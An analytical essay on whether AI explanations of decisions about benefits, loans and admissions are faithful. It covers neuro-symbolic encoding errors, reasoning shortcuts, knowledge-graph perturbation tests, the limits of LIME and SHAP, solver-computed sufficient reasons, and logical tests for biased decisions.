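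In the thesis, Sunny found that the program's verdicts matched those of administrative judges in 42 of 43 hearing decisions. The program was worse at finding the provision at issue. It scored 0.83 for citizenship cases but 0.51 for income cases on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly cited provisions, where 1 is perfect. According to the thesis, it often cited a neighbouring clause on the same subject.

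The conference version uses a different test, with 50 cases and a reversed copy of each, but reports the same scores for every category and the same overall accuracy of 0.977. That number is 42 divided by 43, and no whole number of correct answers out of 50 or 100 would produce it. The new table seems to repeat the old results, so it is hard to know how the program did on the new test.

Reversing the outcome is also an easy test, because it creates a direct contradiction. Real notices go wrong in other ways. The thesis's appendix reproduces a hearing decision from Los Angeles, where the county had ended a woman's benefits, saying she had not completed a semi-annual report. Over a year later, the county conceded that she had sent it on time. The county's reason was lawful but false, and a solver could catch the error only if it already had the correct fact.

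Compatibility with the law is a weak requirement. Suppose the San Diego claimant's income had been $1,500. The rule above covers only incomes over the limit, so "not eligible" would not contradict it, and a solver given only that rule, the income and the outcome would accept the termination. To catch the error, the program must also record as a fact the county's claim that the income was too high, which would contradict the actual income. Alternatively, it could do the harder check of whether the refusal *follows* from the rules and facts.

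### Errors in the encoding step

All of this assumes that the formulas match the law in meaning, but some of those printed in the thesis and the conference version do not.

| Provision | Formula | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A student must meet an exemption to be eligible | if student, then has exemption | A student without an exemption contradicts the rule, whatever the county decides |
| A household counts as resident in a county if it lives and applies there | if lives there and applies there, then eligible | Residence alone is enough for benefits |
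| Gross income must be at or below the poverty level | if income is at or below the level, then eligible | Low income alone is enough for benefits |

The student formula omits the word "eligible", so a solver using it will report a conflict when a county correctly refuses a student who has no exemption. The residency formula has a conclusion that the provision lacks, probably because the language model was prompted to express each clause as a single implication with eligibility as its conclusion. The income formula, which comes from the thesis's list of reference answers for judging the language models, treats a necessary condition as sufficient. The thesis has correct versions of all three rules elsewhere, so these errors need not have affected its results. They still show how easily a solver could produce a valid proof of something that doesn't follow from the law.

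Anyone who knows the law can find such errors by reading the formulas, but an applicant who receives only the conclusion and a citation has no reason to look for them.

Facts can also cause errors, most commonly when one is missing and the system has to interpret its absence. Sunny recounts how eligibility software that Indiana introduced in 2007 interpreted missing paperwork as "failure to cooperate", which led to mass terminations of benefits. A trace of that software would have described the rule accurately but misdescribed the people it was applied to. Ontology reasoners usually treat an unrecorded statement as unknown, whereas databases and answer set programs usually treat it as false. A bank system that treats a missing record as false would tell an applicant "you have no guarantor", while one that treats it as unknown would say "we have no record of a guarantor", which the applicant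 could respond to by sending a form.

Linking errors occur when a program attaches a word or name to the wrong entry. The CalFresh program merges two terms if their embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing their meanings, are close enough. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.85, or a distance of 0.15. In the thesis, concepts from the same legal domain were on average 0.146 apart, and concepts from different domains 0.183. If the program and the thesis use the same kind of embedding, many legally distinct terms are about as close as the ones the program treats as synonyms. Gross and net income, for example, are similar in meaning, but the law sets separate limits for them.

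### A credit model with rules added afterwards

The same questions arise for loans in the prototype described in *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs* (Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino, 2025). The method takes its name from the philosopher Carl Hempel's account of scientific explanation, in which one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. The prototype's laws are 15 hand-written rules about credit risk. One rule, for example, classifies an applicant with more than two existing loans as a high risk.

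Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino describe a model that has to consult the rules before it makes a prediction, but in their experiment they applied the rules afterwards. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on 700 of the 1,000 applicants in a well-known German credit data set. The forest predicted whether each of the other 300 was a good or bad credit risk, and they then used the rules to check the prediction and explain it. One applicant was a good credit risk, according to the explanation, because of a stable marital status, manageable instalments and a loan of more than 12 months.

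The system classified 97% of applicants correctly. All 300 predictions were consistent with the rules, and at least one rule covered each of them. But neither the accuracy nor the consistency shows that the forest classified an applicant as a good credit risk *because* the loan ran for more than 12 months. The paper assumes faithfulness without measuring it, and its planned user study would not measure it either.

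The rules conflict, which makes the perfect consistency score less impressive. One rule classes an applicant with three existing loans as high risk, and another classes an applicant who owns property as not high risk, so the rules can support either prediction for a homeowner with three loans. Classical logic makes this worse, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino acknowledge that the system has no way to handle conflicting rules.

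The paper's comparison with other methods contains a more worrying result. For one applicant whom the forest classed as a bad credit, the rule-based explanation cited the lack of a checking account, while LIME ranked foreign-worker status as the strongest negative influence. The paper prefers the rule-based explanation because it is clearer and fits banking norms. LIME can be wrong, so its ranking doesn't prove that the forest discriminated. But if LIME was right, the rule-based explanation gave a respectable reason and left out evidence of discrimination that a regulator would need to see. Only a test on the forest itself, such as changing the applicant's foreign-worker status and predicting again, could have shown which explanation was more accurate.

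The rules are not neutral either. One favours applicants who are not foreign workers, another penalises those under 25, and a third slightly favours some combinations of sex and marital status, such as single men. The explanations attribute these rules to "banking laws", although they come from financial expertise and patterns in data. Because the rules are written out, a reader can examine them and see, for example, that the formula printed for the rule about under-25s is a copy of the one about property owners.

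A reader could not see from the rules that the data are faulty. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same data set, warns of "severe errors in the coding information" in the version that the prototype used. It also explains that nobody can recover an applicant's sex from the variable for sex and marital status, because single men share a code with women who are not single. A rule that favours single men therefore cannot distinguish them from these women. If the system cited this rule to an applicant, it might report the rule accurately but be wrong about the applicant's sex and marital status.

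Stan and colleagues found that evaluation methods varied widely across the studies they reviewed and that few involved people. They recommend that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy. Rules extracted from a trained network are a surrogate and may not match it. If knowledge is instead built into training, often by penalising the network for breaking a rule, the deployed model may contain no rule that an explanation could cite.

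Hybrid systems are the ones that most plausibly use an ontology to make decisions. Some pass symbols from a neural network to a separate reasoner, some build the rules into the network's structure, and others have the network call a solver when needed. A hybrid can produce a trace of its symbolic steps as it runs, but the trace explains the decision only if the model relies on the symbols and the symbols mean what their names suggest.

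### Models that keep working with a corrupted graph

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models rely on the facts given as explanations for their answers. The models were neural networks that answer multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday facts, such as that a child can be found in a classroom. These networks give each path through the graph an attention score, and many researchers had presented the highest-scoring path as the explanation for the answer.

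Raman and colleagues trained each network on the real graph and froze the network. Then they corrupted every edge of the graph and asked the questions again. In one version, they replaced each relation with the least plausible alternative. In another, they deleted all but ten edges. They also trained a program to choose replacements that made the graph as implausible as possible without hurting the network's accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of the networks on two sets of questions.

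| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph (text-only model) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Real graph | 56.9 | 66.8 |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4 | 66.8 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2 | 66.8 |
| Relations chosen by the trained program | 55.2 | 67.3 |

On OpenBookQA, the network did just as well with a graph of nonsense, or with almost no graph, as it did with a graph of facts. It still beat the text-only model by nearly five points. Perhaps training with a graph had improved how the network processed the questions, so that it no longer needed the graph to answer them. In any case, a path from the graph can't be the reason for an answer that the network would have given without it.

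On CommonsenseQA, however, replacing the relations or deleting the edges eliminated the graph's entire benefit, so the network must have been using some of its content. The trained program preserved about half of the benefit, but it was designed to find corruptions that the network would tolerate. Its success shows that a network can work with a nonsensical graph, but not that every such graph would work. Raman and colleagues got similarly mixed results with systems that recommend music and films. Replacing relations made hardly any difference, while deleting edges often made the system perform worse than one with no graph.

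They also asked three people to rate the highest-scoring paths for questions that another of the networks had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the real graph scored about 0.36 for making sense and about 0.1 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed only slightly, so these numbers are rough, but even the paths from the intact graph were apparently not very plausible.

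These were small models by today's standards, and newer ones may use their graphs better. The test is still worth running on any system that cites a knowledge graph. If a bank's model approves a loan and cites the path "applicant, *has guarantor*, Ms Lee", the bank can change the relation to *lives next door to* and run the model again. If the model still approves the loan, the guarantor was not necessary for the approval. Another reason may have been sufficient, as in the worked example, so the bank should also try applicants for whom the guarantor ought to be decisive.

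### Right decisions from wrong concepts

A reasoner that makes the decision itself would pass that test, since its decision has to follow from its premises. It can still fail if a neural network supplies the premises, as in the loan system that read bank statements. People often consider such systems interpretable because the network's concepts have to fit the rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) examines how a network can learn concepts that fit the rules but have the wrong meaning, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

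*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that should stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the network systematically confuses pedestrians with red lights, the car still stops whenever it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation that it stopped for a red light is false.

The loan rule from the first section, (S and N) or G, has the same weakness. Suppose the bank trains a network to read steady income (S), a clean record (N) and a guarantor (G) from application files, with feedback only on whether each decision was right. S and N are interchangeable in the rule, so a network that swaps them will still lead to the right decision for every possible applicant.

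The refused applicant has a steady income, a past default and no guarantor, but the network outputs "no steady income, no past default, no guarantor". The reasoner correctly refuses the loan, but its only sufficient reason is that the applicant has no steady income and no guarantor. This explanation is wrong about the applicant's income and omits the past default that actually led to the refusal.

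Swapping is only one of many possibilities. Of the eight combinations of S, N and G, five lead to approval and three to refusal. The decisions stay correct as long as the network maps each approved combination to some approved combination and each refused one to some refused one. There are 5⁵ × 3³ = 84,375 ways to do this, and only one gets all the facts right. At the extreme, the network could output "yes" to all three for everyone who should get a loan and "no" to all three for everyone else. The network would then be making the decision itself, and the reasoner would only restate it as rules.

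More data of the same kind won't help. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* points out that shortcuts can survive even when training data contain every combination of concepts, because the right and wrong networks make identical predictions. Marconato and colleagues trace the problem to the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, and show how a shortcut can minimise it. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows that the problem can occur whenever the rules allow a correct decision to follow from wrong concepts and training does not measure how good the concepts are.

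Past discrimination makes this worse. Suppose the bank trains the network on the decisions of loan officers who turned down qualified women. The reasoner's rule is fixed and doesn't mention sex, so the network can reproduce those refusals only by misreading the women's files. The discrimination would again happen before any rule applied.

Shortcuts do show up when the concepts are reused in another task. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from correct sums. Some misidentified digits in ways that still gave the right totals, and these networks failed completely when the task involved new digits or multiplication. A bank could counter shortcuts by training the network on a second decision that uses S and N differently. If a past default raises the interest rate but an unsteady income does not, a network that swaps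 the two will get the rates wrong.

Researchers have proposed several other remedies:

- The most direct is to label some of the concepts, so that training penalises a network for misreading an income even when the decision is right. This costs money, because someone has to read the files.
- *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes to steer the network towards the correct evidence for each concept.
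- *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Designers can look for these before training, as with S and N in the loan rule.

Using a separate network for each document can also help. Suppose one network reads only payslips and outputs S, another reads only the credit register and outputs N, and a third reads only the guarantor's form and outputs G. If no document contains clues to the other two facts, the networks can no longer swap facts. Each can only report its own fact correctly, invert it or give the same answer every time. Only the combination in which all three report correctly gives the right decision in all eight cases, so the 84,375 possibilities shrink to one. Real documents may contain such clues, however, as when a payslip shows that a court is deducting money for an old debt. Biased training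 decisions would also still make the networks more likely to misread the documents.

A bank can also have clerks compare the network's output with a sample of files, or print the encoded facts in the refusal letter. Applicants usually know whether they have a steady job, so they would notice the mistake sooner than anyone who saw only the decision and the rule.

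## What can be proved about LIME and SHAP

Many lenders have no rules or encoded facts to print in a refusal letter, because a learned model scores each application directly. LIME and SHAP can explain any such model, since they need only its outputs on new inputs. Both give each feature a number. Researchers have proved several results that bear on what an applicant may conclude from that number.

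### How LIME works

Take the bank's rule again, approve if (S and N) or G, and suppose that it is hidden inside a model. The applicant has a steady income (S), no past default (N) and a guarantor (G). LIME explains the approval in three steps:

1. It changes some of the applicant's facts at random and runs the model on each altered version.
2. It gives each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the real applicant.
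3. It fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, with errors on heavily weighted versions counting for more. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

Three yes-or-no facts have only eight combinations, so LIME can use them all here. We halve a combination's weight for each changed fact, and count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0.

| Facts that hold | Model's decision | Weight |
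|---|---|---|
| S, N and G | approve | 1 |
| S and N | approve | 1/2 |
| S and G | approve | 1/2 |
| N and G | approve | 1/2 |
| S only | refuse | 1/4 |
| N only | refuse | 1/4 |
| G only | approve | 1/4 |
| none | refuse | 1/8 |

The formula that fits best is

0.15 + 0.22 S + 0.22 N + 0.56 G.

This is a good surrogate, because it agrees with the model about all eight applicants if a total above 0.5 counts as an approval. A reader with the whole formula could work out that the guarantor alone is enough for approval (0.15 + 0.56 = 0.71), but a chart of influences would usually show only the three coefficients.

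However, the coefficients depend on the weights. If all eight versions count equally, the guarantor's coefficient is 0.75 and the other two facts have coefficients of 0.25 each. If each changed fact divides a version's weight by ten, the guarantor's coefficient is 0.17 and the others are 0.08. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, all three coefficients approach zero, because no single change would reverse this approval. The model and the applicant stay the same throughout, and neither determines which neighbourhood is right.

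### How SHAP works

SHAP's formula comes from game theory. In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley defined a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants, according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. SHAP treats the features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds.

The formula needs a value for every group of features, and SHAP uses an expected value. Let *f* be the model's output and *A* a set of the applicant's features. Then *e*(*A*) is the average of *f*(*x*) over all inputs *x* that agree with the applicant on *A*. With *m* features in total, the score of feature *i* is

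score(*i*) = Σ |*A*|! (*m* − |*A*| − 1)! / *m*! × [*e*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *e*(*A*)],

where the sum runs over every set *A* that does not contain *i*.

Suppose someone reveals the applicant's facts one at a time in a random order and, after each one, estimates the decision as the average for applicants who match the facts revealed so far. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the facts in *A* come before *i*. The score is therefore the average change in the estimate when *i* is revealed.

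For the bank's rule, suppose all eight combinations are equally likely. Before the onlooker knows anything, the average is 5/8, since five of the eight combinations lead to approval. If the guarantor is revealed first, the average rises to 1, a gain of 0.375. If it is revealed second, after either of the other facts, the average rises from 0.75 to 1. If it is revealed last, the income and clean record already ensure approval, so the average stays at 1. Each position is equally likely, so the guarantor's score is (0.375 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.21. The income and the clean record get about 0.08 each.

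These scores have properties that make them attractive as explanations. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, list the best known:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. Here they add up to 0.375, which is 1 − 5/8.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every group get the same score, as the income and clean record do.
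- **Additivity:** if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any group scores zero.

Once the value function *e* is chosen, Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies a small set of axioms. But the axioms do not determine the value function, and different choices give different scores. The SHAP software estimates the averages in Shapley's formula by sampling, because the number of feature groups doubles with every added feature.

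### A decisive feature with a score of zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) works through a decision tree for which exact SHAP scores are badly misleading. The tree comes from *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024), where a hypothetical college uses it to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. Its three features are whether the student is an honours student, whether her home is urban, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences.

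| Student | Predicted activities |
|---|---|
| Honours student, whatever the home or field | 1 |
| Not an honours student, arts, urban home | 7 |
| Not an honours student, arts, non-urban home | 4 |
| Not an honours student, humanities or sciences | 0 |

An honours student from an urban home who studies sciences asks why the prediction for her is 1. Honours status is the only sufficient reason, because the tree predicts 1 for every honours student. It is also the only contrastive explanation. Her home and field are irrelevant, meaning that they belong to no sufficient reason.

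The SHAP score for honours status is the sum of what honours status contributes to each group of other facts, with the 12 possible kinds of student treated as equally likely.

| Facts already known | Average before | Average after adding honours | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| urban | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 | +3/36 |
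| urban and sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 | +6/36 |

The contributions of honours status add up to exactly zero, because it lowers the average in two rows and raises it in the other two, and the changes cancel. The urban home gets a score of about 0.083 and the field of study gets −0.5. A student who read these scores as measures of influence would conclude that her field mattered most and that her honours status didn't matter at all.

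Her field gets its score from students unlike her. Learning that she studies sciences lowers the average prediction from 17/12 to 1/2 because it rules out the arts students with predictions of 4 and 7, none of whom is an honours student. When Marques-Silva and Huang change those two predictions to 2 and 3, every honours student still gets a prediction of 1 for the same reason as before, but the score for honours status rises from 0 to 0.28 and becomes the largest of the three.

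The scores have all the properties listed above. For example, they add up to −5/12, the student's prediction minus the average. The null-player property guarantees a score of zero for a feature that never contributes, but a score of zero doesn't show that a feature never contributes.

Scores can also mislead for yes-or-no decisions, such as approvals and refusals. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. In none of them did every relevant feature score zero while every irrelevant feature had a nonzero score, but milder problems were common, and the most frequent affected more than 99% of the functions. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function of this kind with a negative decision that has two sufficient reasons, features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 4 together. Feature 4 scores zero, while feature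 3, which is in neither pair, scores 0.083.

SHAP scores can also mislead when the model is continuous. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous function of two numerical features and explain its output for an input where both equal 1. Whenever the first feature equals 1, the output is the same whatever the second is, yet the first feature gets a SHAP score of 0 and the second gets 1/2.

### How a solver explains a learned model

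Relevance and sufficiency were easy to read off these small examples. For a real model, a logical solver has to compute them. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, explain how this works for boosted trees, a popular kind of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and decides by whether the total is at least zero. One tree in their illustration uses age and income:

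- 30 or over, with an income of at least 50,000: −1
- 30 or over, with a lower income: +1
- from 25 to 29: +3
- under 25: −2

Suppose this odd tree is a bank's whole model and an output of at least zero means approval. The bank approves a 27-year-old with an income of 60,000. A program translates each path through the tree into a logical formula, such as "if age is under 25, then the output is −2". It then gives the solver these formulas, some of the applicant's facts and the statement that the output is below zero. If the solver can make all of these true at once, it has found another applicant who shares those facts and is refused. If it proves that no such applicant can exist, those facts are sufficient for the approval.

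The program starts with all the facts and tries removing them one by one. It first removes the income. Everyone aged 27 gets +3, so the solver finds no counterexample and the income can be left out. When the program also removes the age, the solver finds a 22-year-old whom the model refuses, so the age has to stay. The sufficient reason is that the applicant is 27.

One pass through the features is enough. If a set of facts does not guarantee the decision, neither does any subset of it, so a fact that could not be removed earlier is still needed at the end. Unlike LIME and SHAP explanations, the result is therefore guaranteed to be correct and minimal, as long as the formulas match the model exactly and the solver has no bugs.

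Like HERA's search for reasons, the procedure is both symbolic and post hoc, since the solver runs only after the learned model has produced its decision. A comparison of symbolic with post-hoc methods leaves out this combination, because "symbolic" describes how an explanation is produced and "post-hoc" describes when.

A correct reason can still be selective. For the loan applicant with a steady income, a clean record and a guarantor, a program will report the guarantor if it first tries to remove the income and the record, but will report the income and the record if it first tries to remove the guarantor. The bank chooses the order, so it could steer every explanation towards the facts it prefers to mention. Listing all the sufficient reasons would prevent this, but there may be too many. If a bank requires any 10 of 20 conditions and an applicant meets all 20, the approval has 184,756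 sufficient reasons. Huang and colleagues note that the number of contrastive explanations can also grow exponentially.

### What the guarantee costs

Marques-Silva points out that the number of checks needed to find a single sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of features, so a model with 50 features needs about 50 checks. Each check can be hard, however, and the difficulty varies a great deal with the type of model.

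| Type of model | Finding one sufficient reason |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes and other linear classifiers, monotonic classifiers | Fast algorithms exist, with a running time that grows polynomially |
| Decision lists, random forests, boosted trees | Hard in the worst case, but solvers can often manage it |
| Neural networks | Each check is an NP-complete problem, and large networks are very expensive |

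Chagas and colleagues give an idea of what solvers could handle in 2026. They trained boosted trees on four standard data sets and explained 200 decisions per data set, 100 from each class.

| Data set | Features | Average length, negative class | Average length, positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (telescope signals) | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Adult (incomes in census data) | 14 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 22 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
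| Spambase (spam email) | 57 | 12.5 | 13.3 |

A bank's credit model may well be of this type and size, so exact explanations are a realistic option for lending. But they can be long. One person in the Adult data would receive a list of seven facts: capital gains, capital losses, occupation, age, weekly hours, education and family relationship. The guarantee also covers only people with exactly those values. If an explanation mentions the age of 40, a 41-year-old could not tell whether it would apply to them.

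The guarantee also covers only the predicted class, not the model's confidence. For another person in the Adult data, the model made a positive prediction with 98% confidence, and the solver found five facts that were sufficient for it. But the model's confidence can fall to 51% for people who share those facts. Chagas and colleagues let the user set a minimum confidence, and for this person they found a different set of six facts that guarantees at least 89%. A bank that gave the five-fact explanation would be telling the truth, but it might leave the impression that the model was highly confident about everyone who shares those facts.

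Guaranteed explanations are hard to compute for neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the search by replacing the network with a smaller, simplified one, chosen so that any set of facts sufficient for the small network's decision is also sufficient for the original's. The explanation may then include facts that the original network did not need, so the method gradually enlarges the small network to remove them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, from the end of 2025, addresses the same problem. Even so, anyone who needs a guaranteed explanation for every decision has a strong reason to prefer a tree-based model to a large network.

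### Corrected SHAP scores

The solver's answer is a set of facts, and some users will still want a number for each feature. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep Shapley's formula and blame the value function for the misleading scores. They replace the average *e*(*A*) with

*s*(*A*) = 1 if *A* is enough to guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise.

For the honours student, *s*(*A*) is 1 if *A* includes her honours status and 0 otherwise. Her honours status therefore gets a score of 1 and the other two features get 0. Changing the predictions for arts students from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3 no longer affects these scores, because *s* depends only on whether the prediction stays the same.

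For the loan applicant, the corrected scores are 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 each for the income and clean record. Ordinary SHAP ranked these features in the same order, so the correction does not always change the ranking. It does add a proven guarantee that a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature belongs to no sufficient reason, so an applicant can rely on a zero. Computing the scores from contrastive explanations instead gives the same values.

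The corrected scores are again harder to compute. For some logical circuits, computing ordinary SHAP scores exactly takes only polynomial time, while computing the corrected ones is NP-hard. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also suggest a partial fix that takes less computation, which is to run the existing SHAP software on a function that outputs 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. In the college example, this gives exact scores of 1/2, 0 and 0. On six small decision trees, standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for between 4 and 15 of the 16 or 24 possible inputs, and the modified version never did. However, the fix doesn't help a bank that only approves or refuses, because the new function is identical to the old one for an approved applicant and only reverses the signs of the scores for a refused one.

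*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents nuSHAP, software for the full correction. Létoffé and colleagues report that it took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds on average for ten tables of data and 49 seconds for images of handwritten digits, and that its rankings often differed from SHAP's. nuSHAP is fast because it estimates the Shapley sum from random orderings and, for complex models, checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs.

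The sampling weakens the guarantee considerably. A set of facts counts as sufficient if everyone *in the sample* who shares those facts gets the same decision. If only one applicant in the sample earns £31,417, her income counts as sufficient by itself, even if the model ignores income. Grouping incomes into bands would help, but the result would still apply only to the sample. The theorem about zero scores holds for the model only when a solver has checked all possible inputs.

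### The case for averages

A defender of SHAP can reply that it is faithful to the model, and that its critics are wrong to judge its scores as sufficient reasons. SHAP scores measure how much each fact shifts the expected prediction, averaged over the orders in which the facts could be revealed. In the college example, the average prediction is about 1.4, and someone who learns only that a student is in sciences should lower their estimate to 0.5. A college planning next year's clubs could use that information. The score of −0.5 accurately measures average influence, and honours status scores zero because its effects in different directions cancel.

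This defence seems right to me as far as it goes.

But it gives little help to a refused applicant who wants to know what decided her own case. It also rules out an inference that SHAP users make. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The zero in the honours student example shows why that conclusion does not follow.

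The defender can also object that worst-case guarantees count inputs that never occur. Suppose every real applicant with a clean record also has a steady income. A clean record would then be enough for approval in practice, but a solver would still include the income in its explanation, because the guarantee must also hold for applicants with a clean record and no steady income. Explanations may therefore be longer than necessary. The bank can reduce the problem by adding such constraints to the solver's formulas, but only if it knows them.

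SHAP has a similar problem, since the calculations above assumed that all combinations were equally likely. Under more realistic proportions, with half of the students studying sciences and a quarter each studying arts and humanities, the score for honours status would rise from 0 to 0.125. The exact zero therefore depended on the assumption of equal likelihood. But sciences would still score −0.375, so an irrelevant feature would still have the largest score in magnitude.

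Another argument is that different purposes call for different value functions, and some of SHAP's critics now agree. Huang and colleagues concede that the corrected scores are all-or-nothing, because a set of facts that rules out nearly every counterexample gets the same value, zero, as a set that rules out none. In their example, any two of three features are sufficient, so each feature gets a corrected score of 1/3. They propose a value function that counts the counterexamples a set of facts rules out, which gives the three features about 36%, 21% and 43% of the total. Both sets of scores describe the same decision correctly, so a bank that reports "influence" should say which kind it means.

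In a published defence of SHAP that Létoffé and colleagues quote, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik rely instead on its record. They credit SHAP with contributing to significant discoveries in science, engineering and business, and note that the original paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. The record does count for something in research, where a misleading score may lead to an experiment that exposes it, but no such experiment checks a score used in a refusal letter.

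### What the impossibility theorems establish

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about using SHAP to predict what a change would do. It applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Completeness is their word for efficiency. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

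Suppose that an applicant wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower her credit score, and that she has some procedure for turning SHAP scores into an answer. Let *a* be the procedure's chance of being right in the worst case among models where a higher income helps, and *b* its chance in the worst case among models where it hurts. The theorem says that

*a* + *b* ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin and ignoring the SHAP scores already achieves *a* + *b* = 1.

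The proof is easiest to understand with a model that uses only income. By completeness, the attribution for income then equals the applicant's credit score minus the model's average score. Suppose one model's score rises with income around her £30,000, while another's falls. Changing how each model scores people with very different incomes can make both averages equal to her own score. Both models then give her income an attribution of zero, although a pay rise would raise her score under one and lower it under the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any attribution and any two kinds of local behaviour if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size.

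The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that SHAP misleads about any particular bank's model. It also does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work. But the problem also arises without contrived functions. For a family of simple one-variable polynomials with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the actual slope at least a quarter of the time, and their experiments on real data are consistent with this.

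The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME approximates the model near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues consider it well understood that such local methods can fail for changes that reach beyond this neighbourhood. They prove that, for small enough changes, the model's slope at the applicant's own position always correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. But an applicant who would need another £15,000 is asking about a much larger change.

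They recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly. To find out whether a higher income would help, the bank can raise the income on the application in steps and record each decision. This is simpler than SHAP and answers the applicant's question directly. It becomes impractical when many features may change together, since 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. A solver can help in that case by ruling out whole groups of combinations at once.

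*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and the computer program Lean has checked the proof. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete here means ranking every pair. Suppose that income and rent rise and fall together, and that a bank trains its model twice on slightly different samples. The two models may be equally accurate, with one relying mainly on income and the other on rent. Ranking the two features faithfully for each model would mean changing their order, so a ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe one model or leave the two features unranked.

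A bank that explains one refusal by one model can accept an unstable ranking, because the applicant is asking only about the model that refused her. Sufficient reasons would also differ between the two models, with income appearing in one explanation and rent in the other. Each would be correct for its own model, but an applicant who received both explanations a month apart might reasonably suspect the bank of making up its reasons.

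## How logic detects discrimination in a single decision

Sufficient reasons can also show whether a decision depended on something it shouldn't have. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only the applicant's protected features could reverse it. They call a classifier (the whole model) biased if it would make at least one biased decision. A biased decision can favor or harm the applicant. If a college admits one applicant because of a protected feature and refuses another for lacking it, both decisions are biased.

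They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If one of the reasons contains no protected feature, changing the protected features leaves the facts in that reason unchanged. Those facts guarantee the decision, so it stays the same and is not biased. Conversely, if no change to the protected features would reverse the decision, the applicant's unprotected facts together guarantee it. Removing the unnecessary ones leaves a sufficient reason without a protected feature.

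### Three applicants

In Darwiche and Hirth's example, a college considers whether applicants passed the entrance exam (E), are applying for the first time (F), have good grades (G), have work experience (W) and come from a rich hometown (R). The hometown is protected. The college admits an applicant if

(E and F and (G or W)) or (E and not F and R) or (G and W and R).

Scott, Robin and April all passed the exam and have good grades and work experience. The college admits all three.

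| Applicant | First application? | Rich hometown? | Sufficient reasons for admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | no | yes | {E, G, R}, {E, W, R}, {E, not F, R}, {G, W, R} |
| Robin | yes | yes | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W}, {E, G, R}, {E, W, R}, {G, W, R} |
| April | yes | no | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W} |

All four reasons for admitting Scott include his hometown, so the decision is biased. The college would have refused someone with the same record from anywhere else.

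The decision on Robin is unbiased because two of its five sufficient reasons leave out the hometown. The other three include it, which shows that the classifier is biased. One of them is {E, G, R}: the exam, the grades and a rich hometown. A sufficient reason is minimal, so the exam and the grades alone do not guarantee admission, and the college would refuse some applicant who has both. That applicant cannot come from a rich hometown, because all three facts together guarantee admission. A rich hometown would have reversed the refusal, so the refusal is biased.

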